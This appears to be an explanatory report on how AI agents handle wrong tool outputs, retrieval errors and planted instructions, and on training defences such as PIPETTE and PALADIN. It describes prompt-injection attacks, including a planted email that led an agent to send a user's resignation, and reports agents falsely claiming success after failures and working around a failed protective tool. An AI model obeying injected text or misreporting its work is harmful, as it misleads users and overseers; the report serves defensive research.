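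In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about tool results, documents and search results. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should treat instructions inside any of these inputs as information, not as commands. Anthropic also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which counts against defences that block many legitimate tasks, as label checks did on AgentDojo.

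OpenAI has a similar aim for the agent in its Atlas browser, which it says users should be able to trust as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a maximally intelligent model should resist manipulation better than a human employee, but may be too expensive for some uses. It also argues that filtering inputs still requires judgment, because recognising a well-written attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do so.

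OpenAI does not rely on judgment alone. It compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds the worker can issue, because it expects some customers to deceive the worker.

### Training with noisy tools

Most agents learn in simulated environments where the tools always work. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupts some of what the agent reads during training. Tools return errors, cut their output short, add irrelevant details or give incorrect information. Simulated users are vague, change their minds or mention things that don't matter.

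The training signal is whether the agent completes the task. The agent attempts each task 64 times, and up to half of the attempts contain noise. A separate model grades every attempt, and training makes the behaviour in better-than-average attempts more likely. The strength of this adjustment is the advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Chen and colleagues calculate μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed but only 8 of 32 noisy ones. In a single group, every success would have an advantage of 1. With separate groups, a noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and a clean one 0.58, so the agent learns most from the attempts in which it overcame a fault.

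The noise also increases gradually. When the success rate with one type of noise comes within five percentage points of the clean rate, the program makes that noise more severe and more frequent. Mixing noise in gradually worked better than including it in every training attempt. On food delivery tasks with noise, the smaller of two models succeeded 21.5% of the time after the full method and 16% after ordinary training. It succeeded 13.25% of the time when every training attempt contained noise, and 11.75% without training.

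The table averages the success rates over six kinds of task, including retail, airline and telecom customer service.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, noisy | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 19.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.7% |

Training with noise made the agents more robust and also improved their performance on tests without noise. The gains are modest, however, and the main experiments include every type of noise in training, so they don't show how well the agents would handle an unfamiliar fault.

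Task completion is also the wrong measure for an input requirement. An invoice agent fails the task and gets zero reward whether it pays a thief or stops to ask for help, so a company that wants to know the adoption rate would have to count the two outcomes separately. It would also want to check which tool calls the agent makes. After noise training, the smaller model made 11.4 calls per noisy retail task, down from 13.9. Chen and colleagues interpret this as avoiding redundant calls, but checking the bank record again is redundant only if the first check returned correct data.

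### Training on tool failures

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with worked examples instead of trial and error. They took records of agents using tools, inserted a failure into each, cut the record off there and had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery, which produced over 50,000 examples. For instance, the agent should wait and retry if a service is overloaded, but stop and report the problem if the service rejects its password.

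The model learns to predict the text of these examples, with extra weight on the recovery steps. When it encounters an error during use, it also looks up the most similar case in a bank of more than 55 failures and follows the recovery listed for that case.

In the main test, GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results. Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures without PALADIN and 89.68% with it (the abstract also gives 89.86%). The training accounts for only part of the gain, since the rate fell to 61.4% when Vuddanti and colleagues removed the bank of examples. A rival method, in which a second model helped the agent choose from a prepared list of recovery actions, reached 76.34%.

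The more important result for safety is that training reduced false reports of success. The Gemma agent claimed success after 71% of its failures before training and about 17% afterwards. Such claims make failures harder to notice, as when an agent reports "payment sent" after a timeout.

It is unclear how well PALADIN handles new kinds of error. Vuddanti and colleagues tested errors missing from the bank and report that all four models recovered from more than 79% of them. But each model's rate matches its rate in the main test to one decimal place, so these may not be separate measurements. They also report that it kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools.

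PALADIN's lookup begins when the agent detects an error. It would help the invoice agent when the database times out, but not with the old account number in the bank record, which produces no error.

### Training against planted instructions

To train an agent against indirect prompt injection, a developer needs many attacks that work. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, and the attacker revises the text using the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had succeeded.

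*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which the attacker learns through self-play. OpenAI used this version to train GPT-5.6. According to Appen (2026), a company that supplies training data, the defending models earn their reward by both resisting the attack and completing the original task.

*PIPETTE*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), writes this reward as

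r = u × (1 − a),

where u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and a is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent therefore gets nothing for ignoring an injection and then giving up. But giving up and obeying the attacker both score zero, so the reward doesn't identify which part of the agent's behaviour went wrong. In some of their experiments, agents became much less useful. After a simpler method, which trained the model to copy the actions it would take without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B's completion of clean tasks fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the set of attacks.

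The solution is to score each token, or word fragment, that the model produces. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so the program can calculate how likely the model would be to produce the same token after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and after a note telling it to obey. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the first digit of the thief's account number has a probability of 0.02 after the first note and 0.8 after the second, its score is ln(0.02/0.8), or about −3.7, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. The agent also learns to check whether its latest input contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. With these additions, Llama completed 41% of clean tasks.

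Some of this resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a model was trained on three attack strategies and tested on three others. Training reduced the success rate of attacks on the unfamiliar three from 37.19% to 26.92%. Training on all six strategies did little better, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the only reason attacks still succeeded.

Training an agent to resist instructions in its inputs may also make it dismiss legitimate ones. According to Wallstreetcn's report on the GPT-6 system card (2026), OpenAI observed that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injections. If a bank record contained the note "account under review, do not pay", an agent that ignores every command in its inputs would pay anyway, whereas one that treats the note as information, as Anthropic asks, would stop.

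### When more attacks gave less protection

He and colleagues tested whether training an agent on a larger number of successful attacks makes it safer. They used two existing programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each program attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers then trained the models on the attacks that worked. They tested the trained models on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo, using one set of prewritten attacks and two programs that could revise an attack about 250 times. The table shows the highest share of tasks hijacked by any of the three. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attack generator.

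| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on Qwen and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but in three of the four comparisons, training on PISmith's larger collection left the agent easier to hijack. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the most reward by using that trick everywhere. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their generator could satisfy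 them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure the repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies for each generator. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well each list explained attacks that its generator had never produced. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. PIPETTE, which gives its generator an extra reward for a working attack that the current list can't explain, reached about 0.60. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

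The headline result rests on little evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The other three differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks each. PIPETTE's advantage is more convincing because it appears in all four rows, although its collections also differed in size and sampling.

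The complete PIPETTE method compared well with other defences. On Qwen3-4B, prewritten attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, against 1.7% for CaMeL, and the trained agent completed 58% of users' tasks under attack, against 37% for CaMeL. Two programs that kept revising their attacks were more successful. Training cut the share of tasks hijacked by the stronger program from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. That program used a small model to write the attacks and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a determined attacker might do better.

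### No bound on a trained disposition

These percentages describe how the agents responded to particular attacks, and other attacks could be more effective. An adoption rate measured on accidental faults doesn't predict the rate under attack, because an attacker looks for the cases where it is highest. OpenAI acknowledges that firm guarantees are difficult and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

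A company also can't assume that a measurement for one model will hold for its successor, since the same PIPETTE method left one model four times as easy to hijack as another. OpenAI's cycle of finding attacks and retraining produces a new model to test each time. Published scores are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the attacker in its injection tests had trained against Claude models, so comparisons between its own model and others need caution.

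Even an agent with perfect judgment can't recover information that is missing from its inputs. If the bank record, the contract and the email all give the same outdated account, the agent has no reason to doubt it. Training can at most make the agent ask for confirmation more often, and that requires it to recognise when its evidence is weak.

Defenders of training reply that every other approach also depends partly on the model's judgment. A failure rate from a simulator includes the model's adoption rate. CaMeL's quarantined model decides whether an invoice matches an order, and Pandey and colleagues' voting guarantee holds only if the model reads uncorrupted documents correctly. Better judgment would therefore improve all of these defences.

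The reply is correct, but a mistake can do more harm under some approaches than others. A mistake by CaMeL's quarantined model can only release an approved sum to the account on file, whereas an agent that can use the payment tool freely can pay the thief. OpenAI reports that training stops most of the ChatGPT attacks it knows of, which usually try to extract private information. When an attack gets past the training, software outside the model checks whether information from the conversation is about to reach a third party and, if so, blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it.

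## What agents do when a tool or another agent is wrong

A threshold for input quality can be derived from tolerable harm only if wrong inputs lead to harmful decisions at a stable rate. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the share of inputs that are wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong inputs that the agent adopts. If a company tolerates one bad payment in 1,000 and its agent adopts 40% of the wrong account numbers it receives, the company could accept one wrong bank record in 400. But if the agent adopts 5% of wrong numbers in some conditions and 60% in others, the acceptable rate could be anywhere from one in 50 to one in 600.

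Several experiments from 2026 measure how agents respond when a tool returns something wrong. Most of the planted faults imitate accidents, such as an outdated fact, a miscalculation or a failed call.

### Wrong answers from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) tested 14 models with a search engine, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task). They took a correct output from each tool and changed only the part that the answer depended on.

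- Search: agents answered 418 factual questions. A language model had rewritten the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example by naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one.
- Sub-agent: agents wrote summaries of papers and novels, relying on five-sentence summaries from the sub-agent. One headline claim in each was false.
- Code: agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The tool multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

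The table gives averages over the 14 models. The override rate covers only the items that a model answered correctly without the tool.

| | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Lowest and highest adoption rate of any model | 41.1% and 83.4% | 22.5% and 61.4% | 4.9% and 60.4% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean bad judgment. People give agents search engines because models don't know everything, and an agent that always trusted its memory over search results would get recent events wrong. The override rate measures misplaced trust better, but a model may still have good reason to believe a search result about something that changes often.

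That excuse doesn't apply to facts that never change, yet the override rate for those was still 53.9%. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered search results, several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey whose rocket never reached orbit. The excuse doesn't apply to arithmetic either. The four GPT models in the test solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but adopted the wrong output on 49% to 60% of those they could solve.

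Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the wrong answers and had override rates of 33% to 40%. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points or more, so the ranking of the four models is unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when two tools return wrong results at once. In 54 tasks, an agent had to find a fact about a book, use a table to convert it to a number, and do a calculation with that number. Six models averaged over 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for search combined with code and to 26.2% for a sub-agent combined with code.

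These results are close to what independent errors would produce. In the first combination, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If these errors were independent, agents would avoid both in 0.374 × 0.473 = 17.7% of tasks, compared with the 19.8% they got right. The comparison is rough because agents did not receive both wrong outputs in every run, but it suggests that they seldom used one tool to catch an error in the other. A version of the tasks with only one wrong tool would have tested this directly.

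### What changes the adoption rate

The rates behind the averages vary widely by type of error. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time.

For code, agents were only slightly better at resisting larger errors. The typical error was about 10% in the first test and about elevenfold in the second, where the tool changed its results by a factor of between 2 and 101. The rate at which agents adopted the wrong results fell from 35.5% in the first test to 24.5% in the second. If the results were payments, sending eleven times the amount owed would lose 100 times as much as overpaying by 10%, but agents would be only about a third less likely to do it. A requirement for numerical inputs should therefore guard especially against rare large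 errors, such as 400 chairs instead of 40.

Agents were much less likely to adopt a wrong result when its sign was also wrong (14.7%) than when its sign was right (56.3%). The adoption rate also depended on the operation. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 18.7% of wrong sums but 98.7% of wrong logarithms, presumably because it could estimate sums more easily.

Prior knowledge also made agents less likely to adopt false claims. They adopted 24.0% of the false claims about well-known papers published before their training data ended, and 55.4% of those about papers published afterwards. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rate was 0.7% for claims about nineteenth-century novels and 51.3% for claims about the new papers. An invoice agent has even less prior knowledge to check a claim against, since it can't know a supplier's account number from its training.

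The way information reaches the model can also affect how often the agent adopts it when it is wrong. When Yang and colleagues put the wrong calculation in the user's message instead of returning it through the code tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The same change made almost no difference for search or the sub-agent. The two versions also differed in whether the agent had a tool at all, so the placement may not be the only cause. Even so, a company can't measure its agent's adoption rate by pasting wrong records into a chat window.

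### Instructions and labels

Some of the remedies are easy to apply. Yang and colleagues added one instruction at a time to the prompts of six models and measured the adoption rate again.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare returns with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting returns with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
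| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing returned information with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong information most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents doubt correct information. When the returned information was correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. Making more tool calls did not have this drawback. The experiment's design probably limited its benefit, because every further search produced results edited to support the same wrong answer.

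Labels on the search results had even less effect. When the prompt told agents to consider a result's reliability label, they still adopted 70.3% of wrong answers labeled "Low", compared with 74.9% of those labeled "High". Attributing the result to Reuters, Wikipedia, Reddit or X also made little difference. The models mostly ignored the labels. The source labels in CaMeL and FIDES are much more effective because software enforces them, rather than leaving the model to decide whether to follow them.

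Training on similar search tasks was no more successful. The most consistent method taught models to prefer a response that resisted the error over one that adopted it. It reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and where it did so, accuracy when the returns were correct also fell by 1.7 points. When GPT-OSS-20B was trained on examples that included agents resisting wrong returns, its adoption rate rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. Chen and colleagues' training with noisy tools had made agents complete more tasks, but an agent can do that without becoming more sceptical.

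### Noise chosen to do damage

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed tasks, instead of how often they adopted errors. It added faults to existing tests and ran 24 models on them, counting some models twice because they could run with or without extended reasoning. The tool faults included failed calls, incomplete responses, false information and irrelevant text. These are three of the results on customer service tasks, with reasoning switched on.

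| Model | Tasks completed, normal tools | Tasks completed, noisy tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 31% |

These falls were measured with noise chosen to lower scores, so they don't show the effect of ordinary faults, such as errors in a company's database. A language model wrote the noise, and Wang and colleagues kept revising its instructions to find the version that most reduced the score of a fixed reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while leaving the tasks solvable. They then used those instructions to test every model, which gives a fair comparison between models under difficult conditions.

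Of all the tool faults, failed calls lowered the average score the most, to 0.31. This result could give a company the wrong priorities, because completion scores count a delayed payment and a misdirected one as equal failures. They can therefore make obvious failures look worse than unnoticed ones that do more harm.

The choice of measure may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models lost a larger share of their scores than other models in most settings, and often built elaborate explanations around the noise. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, and found that the models adopted plausible errors less often with reasoning for all three tools. With the code tool, the larger model's rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Both findings could be true, because a model could adopt fewer errors and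 still finish fewer tasks.

Noise in the middle of a task also generally did more harm than noise at the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents are more cautious early on and have fewer choices left near the end.

### One wrong return or many

These experiments compare agents with and without faults, so they measure results at two fault rates. Deriving a threshold requires knowing how results change between those rates, particularly at the low fault rates a company would accept.

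*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) comes closest to measuring what agents do when a tool is wrong. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent small data tables and questions about them, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tools alters some of the tools' outputs, for instance by attributing store B's revenue of $450,000 to store A. The table doesn't change, so the agent can find the error by reading the original rows.

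In the main experiment, the program altered one tool return per run. With normal tools, a GPT model in three agent frameworks succeeded on between 92% and 99% of 118 tasks. With the alteration, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The altered return reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, so the effect of receiving a wrong return is somewhat larger than this drop.

A second attempt undid this damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt, and on all of them when it tried again without seeing its first answer. When asked to verify its first answer instead, it succeeded on 90%, although human annotators who checked 20 of the tasks found both methods equally successful.

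In a controlled test on three public datasets, the success of a second attempt or a review of the original answer depended heavily on access to correct data. When the second attempt received clean data, it was correct in 48 of 48 runs, and the review was correct in 47 of 48. When every return containing the answer was wrong, both methods scored 0 out of 48.

Tao and Yin then altered each eligible return with a probability of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. In 101 of 1,572 runs, all with two attempts, agents adopted a wrong answer after checking it. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned altered data. At a probability of 1, the share of affected runs that ended with the wrong answer ranged from 3% to 38%, depending on the task type and checking method.

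This is the closest available evidence to a dose-response curve, but it isn't precise enough to derive a threshold. One of the three task types had only 13 tasks, and Tao and Yin caution that curves from such small samples may not rise steadily. They also didn't test single-attempt agents at these probabilities, so nobody can separate the effect of the fault rate from the effect of checking.

The missing comparison matters because checking could change how an agent's error rate varies with the rate of wrong returns. Suppose any one return is wrong with probability p. An agent that accepts the last return it reads is wrong with probability p. An agent that reads twice, and recognises the correct value whenever it sees it, fails only if both returns are wrong. If the faults are independent, that happens with probability p².

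| Fault rate, p | Believes the last return (p) | Fails only if both are wrong (p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |

The two agents can't be told apart when every output they receive is wrong, but when 1% of outputs are wrong, one fails 100 times as often as the other. A company that tested its agent only with outputs that were always wrong could therefore set its threshold 100 times too strict or too lax.

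### What the agent does next

A fault may lead an agent to choose a different action, as well as to repeat the wrong information. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, using a simulated retail service where the agent could reply to the customer or use one of 16 tools. They replayed correct conversations up to the point where the agent looked up an order, altered what the lookup returned, and calculated how likely the model was to choose each action next.

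The study compared the correct tool output with three faults. In the first, the call failed with an error message. In the second, the output gave a false order status, such as one that would allow a different kind of change. In the third, the output gave a payment method identifier that was valid in form but belonged to someone else.

After the failed call, the model's most likely action changed at 28 points in the replayed conversations. At 16 of them, the new action was to look something up again, and in 14 of those cases it was to repeat the lookup that had failed. After the false status, the most likely action changed at 15 points. Nine of the new actions would have modified data, and none would have looked anything up again. The false payment identifier never changed the most likely action.

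This supports the distinction between loud and quiet failures. Unlike an error message, a false status looks like an answer, and the company's rules then call for an action that would be right if the status were true. Similarly, the invoice agent would have no reason to repeat a lookup that returned a plausible account number.

The study tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on one kind of task, and its agents didn't carry out the actions. Obvious failures aren't always safe either, since agents in Ma and colleagues' experiments sometimes worked around a protective tool that had failed.

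The two false fields also had different effects, even though they were in the same order record. The strictest limits should apply to the fields that determine the agent's next action, much as Corso and colleagues weight errors by their consequences.

### How quiet failures arise in real tools

In all of these experiments, researchers created the faults. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, instead looked for existing silent failures in 15 scientific databases. They accessed the databases through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to research tools, and manually confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases.

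Information from a database reaches an agent through the database's programming interface, or API, and then through a wrapper, which is code that converts the API's responses into a form the agent can use. Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the failures to an API and 25 to a wrapper. Most of the rest came from the databases themselves or from the agent's interpretation.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem. AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes, shows predictions of their activity on its website but omits them from its API. An agent cannot tell from the API's response that the predictions exist. ClinVar collects reports on genetic variants. Its API marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops that field.

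Sometimes the agent received the data but misunderstood it. In ChIP-Atlas, a database of how proteins bind to DNA, a result's score is −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 50 means Q is 0.00001, but the agent treated the score as a general level of confidence.

Singh and colleagues also describe how an agent can turn an incomplete result into a false claim. If an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records", the answer is wrong even though the API's limit was harmless in itself. The invoice agent could make the same mistake when it checks for duplicate payments. If the payment system returns only the 100 most recent payments and the agent finds no match, it may conclude that the company has never paid the invoice.

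A language model proposed the 198 cases by looking for inconsistencies in the tools' documentation and code, so the 91 failures don't give a fault rate, and Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions aren't representative. The audit is more useful for showing what real faults are like. Many come from the way a tool works, so they affect every similar request. For example, a wrapper that drops a field will drop it again when the agent retries.

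Experiments with random faults are a limited guide to faults that recur on the same request. In ToxicBench, retrying worked well after a single altered return because the fault was gone by the second attempt. But a request that exposes a flaw in a wrapper produces a fault almost every time, so the agent needs another way to get the information. An overall fault rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of failing or that 1% of requests always fail, and retrying helps only in the first case.

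### Errors passed from one agent to another

In many systems, an agent uses another agent as a tool, and that agent can return a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues tested how models respond to this, using four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents. The main agent's only source for each document was a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences. With accurate reports, seven models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report to support a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 94.7% of the time.

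The override rate was almost as high, at 91.9%, but some of the correct answers treated as knowledge were probably lucky guesses. The models scored 40.3% without a report, and guessing alone would give 25%.

The rate was far lower in the summarisation task, at 40.1%, probably partly because an agent writing a summary can leave out a claim that it would have to address if asked about it directly. Even when the sub-agent's summaries were accurate, six of the models included the corresponding true claim in their own summaries only 68.1% of the time. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that agents were more sceptical in this task.

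The difference between these two rates grows in a chain of agents. If each agent independently passes on an error with probability a, the error survives n handovers with probability aⁿ. After three handovers, this probability is 0.401³ = 6% at the lower rate and 0.947³ = 85% at the higher one. Real chains are likely to do worse than 6%, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and each agent can add errors of its own.

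Handovers can also remove the information that would have revealed an error. An agent that receives a truncated list may see that it has exactly 1,000 entries. If it tells a second agent only that "no earlier payment matches", the second agent can't see how long the list was. Untrusted labels disappeared in the same way in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration.

One agent's disagreement may not stop another from taking a bad action. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) planted a risky goal in one of four sub-agents. They found that the coordinating agent still acted on that sub-agent's response in 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it.

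Neither experiment followed an accidental error from its origin through a whole team. Yang and colleagues wrote the errors into the sub-agent's reports, so they measured how often an agent adopts a mistake, not how often sub-agents make one. A company with several agents would need both figures for every handover.

### Can a threshold be derived from these results?

The adoption rate varies by model, tool and kind of error. With the code tool, it ranged from 4.9% to 60.4% between models, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate was five times as high for logarithms as for sums. If a company allowed one failure in 1,000 calculations, it could accept about one wrong result in 190 sums from that model's tool, but only one in 990 logarithms. A threshold copied from another company's agent or a published average would therefore be very unreliable.

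The relation may still be regular enough within a narrow task to set limits. Yang and colleagues could estimate the average adoption rate for search to within about three points, so adoption is steady enough to measure. A company could measure its own agent's adoption rate for each important field and each kind of fault, and use the results to set separate limits. Those limits would hold until the model, the prompt or the tools changed.

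The company could avoid most of this measurement by making a cruder assumption, the worst case, in which its agent adopts every quiet error. If it tolerated one bad payment in 1,000, it would then accept at most one payment in 1,000 with a harmful error in its inputs. If the actual adoption rate were 40%, this limit would be two and a half times stricter than necessary, but that may cost less than measuring the rate and risking a mistake. The limit would stay the same however well the agent checked its inputs. The company would also need to know how often quiet faults occur in its own systems, and the ToolUniverse audit suggests that many companies don't know this.

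An experiment that varied only the fault rate would give a better answer. Testers could give one agent a realistic task, such as paying invoices in a copy of a company's systems, with about ten tool outputs to read in each run. They would make none, one, two, five or all of the outputs wrong, with 1,000 runs at each level, and count bad payments instead of wrong answers. If the agent failed in 10% of runs at a given level, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

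In half of the runs the faults would be independent, and in the other half they would share a cause, such as a clerk's mistake copied into several records. The testers would also run the agent with and without a second attempt, the comparison missing from ToxicBench. They would use the runs with one or two wrong returns to predict the failure rate with five, then repeat the experiment with the next version of the model. If the predictions held for both versions, a company could derive a threshold from a modest number of tests. If they held only for the first, the company would need a new threshold with every update.

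## What retrieval errors do to answers and actions

Like a wrong tool output, a search that omits relevant information can mislead an agent, even if every document in the collection is correct. Suppose the invoice agent searches the furniture maker's file of several hundred emails, orders and delivery notes, and reads only the top five results. If the sixth is a message from the warehouse saying that the chairs arrived broken, the agent will miss the message and pay for the chairs.

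Experiments on retrieval are also more useful for setting thresholds than most experiments on faulty tools, because researchers can test the same agent with different search engines and get results at many levels of retrieval quality.

### How searches fail

Most search tools work in one of two ways. A keyword search scores each document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight; BM25 is the standard method. An embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "broken" with "damaged on arrival", but may confuse two order numbers that differ by one digit. With either method, the agent often sees only the opening lines of a few documents and must open one to read the rest.

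Retrieval has four main faults:

- The search misses a document the agent needs, such as the warehouse's message.
- It finds the document among distractors, such as delivery notes for other orders of chairs.
- It returns an outdated document, such as last year's price list.
- It returns documents that contradict each other, such as a contract and a later email with different account numbers.

### Recall and precision

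Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Suppose four documents matter for the payment: the order, the delivery note, the bank record and the warehouse's message. If the search returns five documents, including three of these four, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Because agents search repeatedly, researchers often count every document an agent has seen during the task, as *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) does.

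Recall and precision don't measure harm. If the agent misses the delivery note, it may ask for it and pay a day late, but if it misses the warehouse's message, the company loses $12,000. Recall is 75% in both cases. Precision has the same weakness because a canteen menu and a superseded bank record each count as one irrelevant document.

### Changing the search engine under the same agent

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. Annotators checked which pages support each answer (about six per question), so researchers can calculate an agent's recall. The table compares BM25 with an embedding search, Qwen3-Embed-8B.

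| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embedding | Searches, BM25 | Searches, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

The better search engine made these agents more accurate and let them finish with fewer searches. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. So most of its errors came from searching, but even with a perfect search engine it would have answered about one question in 15 incorrectly.

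In *AgentIR* (2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues tested eight search methods on the same benchmark. These are the results for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-weight research agent.

| Search method | Recall | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-Rewriter (a model expands the query) | 40.2% | 31.1% | 34.6 |
| BM25 | 46.8% | 34.0% | 32.9 |
| Agentic-R (adds the original question to the query) | 47.7% | 44.7% | 31.1 |
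| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 59.9% | 48.7% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 61.8% | 50.7% | 30.4 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 63.6% | 51.0% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B, results reordered by a model | 68.4% | 55.7% | 28.9 |
| AgentIR-4B (also reads the agent's reasoning) | 78.9% | 66.3% | 25.9 |

Recall and accuracy are both 32 percentage points higher with AgentIR-4B than with BM25. The other two agents in the study also gained roughly one point of accuracy for each point of recall. These results are much closer to a dose-response curve than any from the experiments with faulty tools.

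However, recall doesn't fully determine accuracy. BM25 and Agentic-R differ by less than one point in recall but by almost 11 in accuracy, possibly because Agentic-R finds more of the pages that contain the answer itself. The curve ends at 79% recall, so it gives no direct evidence about the much higher levels a payment system would need.

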